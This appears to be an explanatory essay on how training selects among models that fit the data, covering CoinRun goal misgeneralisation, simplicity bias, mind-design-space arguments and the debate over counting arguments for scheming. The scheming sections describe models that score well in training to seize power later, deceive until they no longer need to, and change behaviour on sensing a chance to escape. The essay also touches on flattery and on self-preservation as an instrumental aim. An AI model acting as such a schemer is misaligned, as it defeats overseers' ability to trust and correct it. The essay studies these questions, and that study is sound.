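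In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied models used in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. For each task, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and that did equally well on the ordinary test. The models' results diverged on stress tests, which probe how a model behaves under particular conditions that matter in use.

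Differences between models on the stress test matter because a bad result alone could have another cause. Suppose ten models all score 90% on the ordinary test. If all ten fall to 70% on the stress test, the new conditions may be harder, or every model may have learned the same wrong rule from the training data. If some stay near 90% and others fall to 60%, the method can produce good solutions, but the objective did not favour them. D'Amour and colleagues found the second pattern, and their results suggest that developers can often require better behaviour under stress without losing performance on the ordinary test.

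Models built after 2020 can have the same problem. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, treats underspecification as a reason why a model with good test results may behave in ways that clinicians can't accept. It uses what clinicians have learned from experience to constrain the model, and examines the effect at different degrees of underspecification. Adding this knowledge rules out behaviours that the original objective scored equally, just as scoring the alarm in more situations does.

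In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently.

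This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. In an ordinary failure of skill, the agent would instead die or get stuck on the way. The word "goal" needn't imply anything about the agent's inner workings, since the experiment shows only which of two behaviours training produced.

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level in training. This small amount of variety was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins placed anywhere. The reward alone didn't rule out an agent that searched only the last fifth of the level, because no training coin lay outside it. Something else in the training process must have favoured the more general behaviour.

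The original agent may not have ignored the coin completely. Di Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin at all. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. It also describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and that turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

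### Why random parameters favour simple behaviours

Neural networks produce some behaviours more easily than others, so we can't tell which of the tied behaviours training will find just by counting them. Each setting of a network's parameters produces one behaviour, but many settings can produce the same one. A behaviour that a large share of settings produce is easier to find by chance.

Even the smallest possible network shows the effect. Consider an alarm with one yes/no sensor and two parameters, a weight $w$ and a bias $b$. When the sensor reads no, the alarm rings if $b$ is positive, and when it reads yes, the alarm rings if $w + b$ is positive. This allows four behaviours: always ring, never ring, follow the sensor, or do the opposite. If we draw both parameters at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the sensor makes a difference only when $w$ has the opposite sign to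 $b$ and is larger in size. Each condition has a probability of one half, so the two behaviours that use the sensor together have a probability of one quarter. The two that ignore it have the other three quarters, although they are only half of the possible behaviours.

Researchers at Oxford have studied the same effect in deeper networks. In 2018 Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that networks generalise well because most of their parameter settings produce simple functions. A function here is a behaviour. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the idea on functions with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, such functions.

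They took a network with ten layers of 40 units, which is large enough to produce every one of these functions, and drew its parameters at random 100 million times. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and used a method related to file compression to see how much repetition the row contained. The probability of a function $f$ falls exponentially as its complexity $K(f)$ rises. In earlier work the group had expressed this as an upper limit:

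$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This tendency is a simplicity bias, a built-in version of Occam's razor.

The exact strength of the bias is crucial because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. For every function with a complexity of 50 bits, there are about a thousand ($2^{10}$) with a complexity of 60. If each 60-bit function is a thousand times less probable than each 50-bit one, the two groups have the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found approximately this balance in ordinary networks. With a slightly weaker bias, the complex functions would have the higher total probability.

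They could test this because they could weaken the bias in one type of network. When they drew its initial parameters from a bell curve eight times as wide, the network still favoured simple functions. They estimated that the simplest came up about $10^{25}$ times as often as the average function. But this bias was no longer strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

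They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, functions that fit the 64 training inputs perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with the strong bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weakened bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

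Because of the bias, training reaches only a minute part of the passing set, but that part still contains a good deal of variety. Over 1,000 training runs from different starting parameters, the networks settled on many different functions, all with perfect scores on the training inputs. The most common function was typically simpler than the target when the bias was strong, and the functions were typically more complex than the target when it was weak.

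The experiment is limited because the network had only seven yes/no inputs and had to classify them rather than act over time. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks trained on standard image sets, where a wider spread of initial parameters made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. They couldn't calculate the full probabilities for these networks, so their argument here relies on the resemblance to the smaller system.

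### Volume or path

There are two explanations for why training finds simple functions. According to the volume account, gradient descent works roughly like drawing random parameters until a setting fits all the training examples. The chance of finding a function then depends on the share of parameter space that produces it, and the steps of training matter little. According to the rival account, the path matters more, because gradient descent is biased towards some solutions regardless of how much parameter space they occupy.

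The best evidence for the volume account is that it predicts results. In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared the probability that training finds a function with the probability that random drawing would find it. The two were similar to a first approximation across many networks and datasets. The 2025 paper also predicts how complex the trained functions will be. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For 64 examples, this is about 0.1% for a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, and practically zero for one that is wrong on half. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the probability that random parameters produce a function of each complexity. The result closely matched the results of 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training set sizes.

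A two-parameter example shows how the path could matter. Suppose a model has parameters $p$ and $q$, and its only training example requires $p + q = 2$. Infinitely many pairs fit perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes $p$ and $q$ by the same amount, so from (0, 0) it arrives at (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it arrives at (2.5, −0.5). If the output for some unscored input is simply $p$, the two trained models give 1 and 2.5. The starting point and the rule for taking steps determine which solution training finds here, and the volume of solutions has no effect.

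Evidence from real networks also supports the view that gradient descent has a bias of its own. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kalimeris and others, which found that gradient descent learns functions of increasing complexity during training, so a run that stops as soon as it fits the data may stop at a simple one. Mingard and colleagues also accept that gradient descent can add useful biases, and that it probably enables networks to learn features, meaning internal descriptions of the input that suit the task. Feature learning is likely an important reason why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets. However, they also cite Chiang and others (2023), who argue that generalisation can be explained without any bias from gradient descent.

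The experiment with weakened bias doesn't fully separate the accounts, because widening the spread of the initial parameters also changes where training starts. A network that starts from a complex function and moves to a nearby solution would probably end with a complex one too. The close numerical match is therefore better evidence for the volume account than the drop in accuracy is.

Volume probably explains most of why large networks generalise at all, at least in small classification problems. It may explain much less about how the most capable systems differ from one another. In the 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard and colleagues attributed much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases well beyond simplicity. The published version attributes it more specifically to biases that the training procedure introduces. On either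 account, counting the behaviours that fit the data is a poor way to predict a trained system's behaviour, including its goals, because training gives those behaviours very unequal chances.

### No Free Lunch

A bias towards simple functions can't help with every problem. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996, all learners do equally well on unseen inputs, on average across every possible target function. This parallels Leike and Hutter's result that no behaviour is better than another across all environments.

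We can prove a small case with the four-sensor alarm. Suppose a learner has seen the right responses in eight situations and has to guess the other eight. There are 256 possible sets of right responses for those eight. For every set in which a guess is right, another set differs only in that situation and makes the guess wrong. Each guess is therefore right in exactly half of the sets, so every learner gets four out of eight on average across the 256 sets, whether it looks for patterns or tosses a coin.

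A learner that favours simple functions must therefore offset its successes on some functions with failures on others. Suppose all the responses it has seen are "stay silent", so it guesses that the alarm never rings. If the alarm should never ring, it gets all eight unseen situations right. If the alarm should ring in all eight, it gets none right and does much worse than the coin tosser.

The theorem matters little in practice because real problems aren't a random sample of all possible functions. Nearly all possible functions have no pattern to learn, so a method's average performance over all of them is a poor guide to its performance on the few that have one. The problems people give to neural networks have structure: neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar colours, and physical laws hold from one day to the next. Mingard and colleagues take the success of deep networks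 across the sciences as a sign that the networks' biases match something deep about the natural world. That conclusion may partly reflect selection, because scientists report networks' successes more often than their failures.

Even in a structured world, the simplest rule that fits the training examples may be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem deserves suspicion. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, so a trivial solution probably relies on a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data. "Run to the right" may be such a solution in CoinRun, since it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. The paper proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts. If the small network can solve part of a hard task, that part probably contains a shortcut.

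## The argument that human minds are a small part of the space

Many people who write about artificial intelligence believe that human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the best-known picture of this. It describes a sphere that contains every possible mind, with all of humanity as a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still people in some sense. Around that is a larger region of posthuman minds, which transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains minds too strange to count even as posthuman.

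In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which starts from the same idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the political theorist Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. He argues that their personalities seem vastly different because we judge them by comparison with other people. Their brains would look nearly identical side by side, and under a microscope they would show the same cortical layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters.

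We can put the argument into numbered steps:

1. There are a very large number of ways to build a mind.
2. All human brains share one design, so human minds lie close together in the space of designs.
3. The further apart two designs are, the more differently the minds think.
4. Therefore, most possible minds think very differently from people.

The conclusion that human minds are a small part of the space requires possible designs to differ widely as well as be numerous. Yampolskiy's infinite series of minds with different favourite numbers shows that a large number of designs need not differ much. Yudkowsky argues from biology that designs can differ widely. ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, because evolution can hardly change a part once many others depend on it. AI designers don't have to keep such parts, so two AI designs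 might be less alike than a person and a petunia. This is a good reason to think that designs can vary widely, but it doesn't show how widely the competent ones vary.

The claim that humans lie close together is true of anatomy. Yudkowsky adds that members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much, presumably because a child's genes come from two parents and have to work together. However, a shared design doesn't guarantee similar thinking. The ten-layer network that Mingard and colleagues studied can, with different parameters, produce two functions that give opposite answers to every input. If people think alike, it must also be because they have similar initial wiring, bodies and upbringings. Bostrom himself notes that seemingly small differences can profoundly affect how a brain functions.

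### Distance needs a measure

The step from design to thinking is the weakest part of the argument. Very different designs can produce the same behaviour, as when Block's lookup table gives the same replies as a person. A small change to a design can also reverse its behaviour. If an alarm is programmed to "ring when the first sensor reports yes", replacing "yes" with "no" changes its response in every situation.

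We could avoid this problem by measuring distance between behaviours directly, for example by counting the situations in which they differ. Two randomly chosen behaviours of the ten-sensor alarm disagree, on average, in 512 of the 1,024 situations, and in more than 99% of pairs the number is between 464 and 560. Nearly all pairs of behaviours are therefore about the same distance apart. The behaviours that agree with any chosen one in at least 90% of situations make up a negligible share of the space, as those with 90% accuracy did. By this measure humans would be a tiny dot, but so would any other group of similar minds, because the space is so large.

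Counting every situation equally is also an arbitrary choice. A language model behaves much more like a person than a chimpanzee does in written conversation, but the chimpanzee is far closer to a person in climbing, eating and caring for young. Anyone who wants a single measure of how differently two minds behave has to decide how much each kind of situation matters.

Bostrom is right that our intuitive scale comes from comparing people with one another, but he doesn't offer a better one. He compares the two brains by anatomy, which is no more neutral a scale than personality. The diagram doesn't provide a scale either. SE Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the posthuman region covers about half of the diagram, although the minds people have a reasonable chance of creating are a tiny share of all possible minds.

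Even if these objections are right, some possible minds differ greatly from ours on almost any sensible measure. But we can't infer from the diagram that most possible minds do, or that most competent ones do.

### Two to the trillionth power

Yudkowsky supports his view by counting the minds whose makeup fits in a trillion bits. There could be about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of them, a number with about 301 billion digits. He writes that any claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

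The word "chances" wrongly suggests that each mind's properties are drawn independently. If they were, and each mind had a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking a rule, some mind would almost certainly break it. But a single reason can rule out every exception, however many cases there are. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, for example, and none is prime, because all of them are divisible by 2. Similarly, Rice's theorem guarantees that no program in Yudkowsky's space is a general test for whether other programs show intelligence.

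Capable minds may have features in common even if the space of possible minds is large. Bostrom argues that many of them would share certain intermediate aims, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent continues to exist and keeps the same goal. He calls this instrumental convergence. Because it is a claim about what capability requires, we have to assess the reasoning behind it and can't refute it by counting possible minds.

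The count also doesn't show how common a property is. Suppose we can guarantee some property by fixing a particular billion bits of a mind's design and letting the rest vary. Then $2^{999{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ minds have the property, but they are only one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of all minds in the space. Someone drawing minds at random would almost certainly never find one, though an engineer who knew which bits to fix would find one at the first attempt.

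Yudkowsky draws a more modest conclusion than the diagram might suggest. He warns readers against saying that all minds do something or that none do, especially when they have only imagined what they would do in the mind's place. The passage works well as a warning. He also calls it a trick question to ask what AIs will be like, because the term "AI" covers so many different things.

### What exists and what people will build

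Even if the space contains strange minds, people won't necessarily build them. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most published books aren't, because authors don't choose letters at random. To predict what artificial minds will be like, we need to know how people will choose among the possibilities.

Bostrom treats the two claims separately. He describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want even if almost any goal is possible. Its designers may succeed in giving it the goal they intended. It may inherit human motives if they build it by copying a human brain in detail. Or we may be able to infer its intermediate aims from instrumental convergence. His one claim about building is that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than human-like values. He bases this on the complexity of human values, not on the size of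 the space.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing ways to achieve goals. A very intelligent agent might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. There are exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

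Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent might not discover what is truly worth wanting and then want it. He can support this with David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be excellent at planning without ever acquiring those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We may call this man irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to move his pain to Tuesdays.

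This version of the thesis depends on whether the ability to plan is separable from the aim of the plan, not on the size of the space. Small systems can illustrate that separation. Some of the search programs in the spinning-top experiments looked for ways to lose, using the same kind of search that others used to win. Yudkowsky's 2013 version, which Gyges quotes, does depend on size, because he claims that mind design space is huge enough to contain agents with almost any set of preferences. That is a weaker argument for a similar conclusion, because a huge space can lack things, just as the infinitely many even numbers above 2 include no primes.

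Gyges finds Bostrom's thesis roughly correct, though intelligence and goals are at least slightly related in some cases. Gyges disputes the step from possible goals to likely ones. In the 2013 text, Yudkowsky also wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would do nothing worthwhile by human standards, since a random goal is unlikely to be the right one. That is plausible, but nobody proposes to choose an AI's goals at random. Gyges also quotes a stronger claim from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it. Defending that claim requires explaining why training wouldn't select the right preferences.

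### Counting the models that pass training

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined the possibility of what he calls schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, for the sake of some other goal. He concludes that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some form of counting argument.

Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. Its goal might be to get gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these could give it a reason to score well now. So more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward. Carlsmith uses the term "strict counting argument" for the inference that,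 without further information, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

This argument is better than one about random minds because it counts only models in the passing set. It avoids the objection that people build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. But Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict version either, since it assumes that training is equally likely to pick each model in the set. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate by counting restaurants. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he went.

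Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a large difference in the number of possible goals. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. Training could then offset that ratio in 100 steps, which is very few for a large training run. Carlsmith invented these figures for illustration. The argument also requires something in training to favour the non-schemer. If both models score equally well, the objective alone does not. He suggests that training might still favour the non-schemer because scheming takes extra computation.

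Carlsmith is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. It seems that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid it. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. The argument still depends partly on the number of goals. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that is just one peculiar goal.

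### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the strict argument would also imply, wrongly, that training nearly always produces a network that overfits, meaning one that matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, whereas one that generalises has to do something specific.

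A network that learned to add four-digit numbers illustrates this. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ functions assign a sum to every pair. The network trained on only 992 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all of those right, and the share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. But the trained network generalised to new problems.

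Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed in an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite. They changed the objective so that it rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on the test, although many of the bad networks had similar parameters.

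Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. One of their examples is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, it is 1/4. Counting models involves a similar choice, because we could spread probability evenly over goals, behaviours or parameter settings, and each would give schemers a different share.

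Belrose and Pope consider one way to defend an argument based on counting possible goals. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to each possibility, and the philosopher Michael Huemer would apply it only to variables that explain the others. If an AI had one component that stored its goal and another that could pursue any goal stored there, the goal would explain the behaviour, so we might spread probability evenly over goals but not over functions. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce this structure, because a component that can pursue any goal has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need. On their view, an AI's goal is mostly a convenient summary of its behaviour. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

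Their argument justifies far less confidence than that figure expresses. The parody shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict the results of training, but discrediting an argument for scheming doesn't provide evidence that scheming is unlikely. Matthew Barnett, who agrees that the strict version is very weak, commented on the essay that the hazy version is still weak evidence. Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising as humans want also needs qualification. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned a sensible rule rather than one of the countless arbitrary ones, but not the rule its designers wanted.

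### What to count

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. There may be only one function that continues a straight line correctly, but a huge number of programs implement it, because any amount of irrelevant text can be added to the shortest one. Suppose all programs have 1,000 bits. If the rule for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 are free, which gives $2^{900}$ programs. If memorising the training points takes 600 bits, only 400 are left for everything else, including arbitrary answers on new points, which gives $2^{400}$ programs. A count of programs therefore favours the line by $2^{500}$ to 1, so it doesn't predict overfitting.

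Belrose answered that giving shorter programs more weight is a substantive assumption and has nothing to do with indifference. But the same weights follow if we treat each bit of a program as equally likely to be 0 or 1, since any particular first 10 bits then have a probability of $2^{-10}$. The weighting is therefore a form of indifference, but it still rests on a substantive assumption, which is that we should be indifferent about bits rather than functions.

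In a later comment, Steven Byrnes describes the counting argument and the argument from simplicity as two versions of the same argument, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to vary. He thinks the parody also fails for another reason. An AI that can plan and deceive could succeed in training with almost any goal, by giving the right answers until it no longer needs to. However, he accepts that the CoinRun agents were far from capable of this kind of scheming, and that the count provides negligible evidence if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

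Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues that a sound version of the argument would have to compare the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming with the volume that doesn't. Hubinger's bits and Byrnes's simple specifications are not network parameters, so counting them doesn't make this comparison. Comparing volumes is much harder than counting functions, because it requires knowing how many ways a network can implement each behaviour. Turner notes evidence that a function's share of parameter space is a good guide to how likely training is to find it, as Mingard and colleagues also found. Nobody can yet calculate these shares for scheming in a large model, so he concludes that the existing counts provide almost no evidence.

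### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith replied that it might have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had seen how neural networks behave. He extended the story of Bob by supposing that the town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that we learn Bob spent last week playing golf. We would have been wrong to bet on the cinema, but that doesn't mean we should now ignore the number of Chinese restaurants when we guess where he ate.

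The success of neural networks counts against scheming only if whatever makes them generalise also makes them avoid scheming. Carlsmith asks what that property could be. Consistency between training and later use isn't enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. The property might be simplicity, but then we have to find out whether schemers are simpler than other models.

Belrose and Pope offer some candidate evidence about the biases of training. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it detects a subtle cue that it can escape. Evidence of this sort could settle the matter, but their essay only sketches it. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about the biases of training would make the count much less important.

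Gyges compares counting arguments with the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution keeps and modifies proteins that work rather than drawing whole proteins at random, and the working versions tend to resemble one another. For example, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike. AI developers also start from existing systems, and they train on data that mostly comes from people, so Gyges thinks we should study the minds we can reach from where we are.

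The comparison is effective against any argument that assumes a random draw, but less so against Carlsmith's hazy version. Natural selection favours proteins that work, and they need no further purpose, whereas the worry about schemers is that training favours models that perform well but leaves open why they do. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster, and denies only that the size of the space makes one inevitable.

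A simple identity shows how much a count can contribute. Let $N_s$ be the number of schemers in the passing set and $N_n$ the number of non-schemers. Let $\bar p_s$ and $\bar p_n$ be the average probabilities that training produces any particular one of each. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_s}{N_n} \times \frac{\bar p_s}{\bar p_n}$$

If schemers are $2^{100}$ times as numerous but each is $2^{110}$ times less likely, training is about a thousand times more likely to produce a non-schemer. Counting gives only the first factor, while the second depends on training and can be just as extreme. In the small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, the simplicity bias roughly cancelled the much greater number of complex functions, so a count alone would have been badly misleading.

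Counting the goals a system could have after successful training can show that success doesn't guarantee a particular goal. The count can also give us some reason to investigate when we know almost nothing about which goals training favours. It can't justify a confident forecast in either direction. The same limits apply to the argument that human minds are a small part of the space of possible minds. Even if strange minds vastly outnumber human-like ones, a training method that favours human-like behaviour strongly enough will mostly produce human-like behaviour.

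### An argument from optimisation pressures

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also describes animal intelligence as a single point or a little cloud in a large space. His argument, which doesn't rely on a count, is that language models differ from animals because different pressures shaped them.

Natural selection shaped animals to survive and reproduce in a dangerous physical world. Karpathy traces several features to this: a continuous embodied self, fear and anger, drives for power and status, and much brainpower devoted to understanding others. Animals also had to be competent at many things, because failing at any one could kill them.

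Language models acquire most of their behaviour by learning to predict human text, so they imitate whatever is in the training data. Training on task rewards then encourages them to guess what kind of task they face and how to score well on it. Finally, companies compare versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the ones people use more, which encourages flattery. A model doesn't die when it fails at a task, so its abilities can be very uneven. Karpathy's example of a weakness is counting the letter r in "strawberry".

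This argument is about minds that people have built, so it doesn't have to infer what is likely from what exists in the space of possible minds. It also leads to more specific predictions than the diagram. For example, if selecting for user approval encourages flattery, models selected less heavily for approval should flatter less. But Karpathy presents the comparison as a list, without measurements, and phrases such as "craves an upvote" are metaphors for behaviour. Different pressures can also produce the same behaviour, since two kinds of training might require the same skill.

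Training on text prediction also makes models more like people. Karpathy calls language models humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence, but considers the contact muddled because the models are still rooted in animal intelligence through the human artefacts they are trained on. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, he described them as ghosts or spirits that start from a different point in the space of intelligences because they learn by imitating humans. He thought developers could and should make them somewhat more animal-like over time. Models can be both non-animal and rooted in animal intelligence if the first describes their mechanism and the second their behaviour, since a process very unlike evolution can produce a system whose writing closely resembles ours.

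## Whether some intelligence is beyond human understanding

A system that writes much as people do is fairly easy to follow, even if its mechanism is strange. Other kinds of intelligence might be beyond our understanding. A computation could take longer than a human lifetime, or we could check every step of one and still not understand why it works. We could also fail to recognise the behaviour as intelligent at all.

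### A proof too long to read

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. We can do this up to 7,824, but not once we include 7,825. Their proof takes up about 200 terabytes. Someone who read 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

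Each step is easy. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. The computer followed chains like this through about a trillion cases, and every case ended in a contradiction. We can check any step we like, but the proof contains no general reason why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than some other number.

A computation isn't hard to understand just because it is long. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by the school method takes about a trillion single-digit multiplications, which would take a person more than 30,000 years at one per second. But anyone who understands long multiplication knows why the method would give the right answer.

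It is also possible that no better reason exists. Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to learn its outcome is to run it step by step. If the colouring problem is like this, a far greater mind would also have to go through the cases. It would finish sooner, but it would find no explanation that we had missed. To show that some intelligence is beyond human understanding, we need an explanation that another mind could grasp and no human could.

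### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans have already run into a problem whose answer they can't grasp, the mind–body problem. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) defines a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to it. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons still exist. A mind may even see a problem clearly when the answer is closed to it. McGinn imagines a mind that can only form ideas by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds do. It might notice that physical events need explaining, but it would never form the concept of an atom.

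McGinn's example of something humans can't understand is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, since the alternative is a miracle. Introspection doesn't reveal this property, because it shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain doesn't reveal it either, he argues, because we observe only the brain's physical properties, and we need only more physical properties to explain those.

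McGinn also argues that we can't have a complete theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences. Such a theory would let us understand what echolocation is like for the bat, and he thinks we can't form a concept of that without having such experiences ourselves.

This assumes that nobody can understand a theory of an experience without knowing what the experience is like. We might learn from a theory which echoes a bat can distinguish, and which ones seem similar to it and why, without being able to imagine any of them. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) makes a related objection: we may still be able to represent a theory that our minds find unnatural. Quantum mechanics may be an example, since physicists use it with great success even though many say it makes no intuitive sense.

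McGinn concedes that a long history of failure is suggestive but not conclusive. He also mentions John Locke's belief that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, an awkward precedent because Locke now seems to have been wrong. *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019) reports that McGinn acknowledges his thesis expresses an intuition and isn't properly an argument. Even if McGinn is right about humans, it doesn't follow that any other mind could understand how consciousness arises.

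### Wolpert and the form of mathematics

The physicist David Wolpert makes a broader case for limits to human understanding, one that doesn't depend on consciousness. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) starts from the paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't answer questions about physics and can't even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether humans, too, are unable to conceive of some ideas as basic as the idea of a question. He sets aside known limits, such as Gödel's theorem that some mathematical statements can't be settled within a given system, because we can describe those limits.

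Some of Wolpert's reasons come from evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should have given us little more ability than hunter-gatherers needed. Our working memory, for example, holds only about seven items. But by this reasoning, we shouldn't have been able to discover particle physics. Wolpert answers that language, writing and machines have greatly extended our original abilities, perhaps without adding any new kind of ability.

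He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species that has lived on Earth lacks abilities it would need to understand reality fully. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all of the first $n$ cases have a property, the next one has it with a probability of

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The record contains billions of species, so we almost certainly lack some of these abilities too. However, a species that understood everything could draw the same conclusion about itself from the same record, so we can't use the record to determine whether we are that species.

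Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of human mathematics. Every statement and every proof is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set. For instance, "1 + 1 = 2" is a sequence of five symbols. Human language has the same form, and it developed for everyday conversation, not for studying the foundations of physics. Wolpert finds it suspicious that this form should also be adequate for describing all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might also believe, wrongly, that they could describe everything.

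Wolpert interprets category theory the same way. This branch of mathematics describes almost all the others in terms of objects and the arrows between them. He suggests that this may only show that the people who created mathematics are simple, though many people take it as a sign that mathematics itself is simple underneath.

Finite sequences of symbols do have a provable limit on what they can describe. Like Yampolskiy's programs, they all fit in one numbered list. No numbered list can contain every rule that answers yes or no for each whole number, because we can always construct a missing rule by giving, for each number $n$, the opposite of the $n$th rule's answer for $n$. Nearly all such rules therefore have no finite description.

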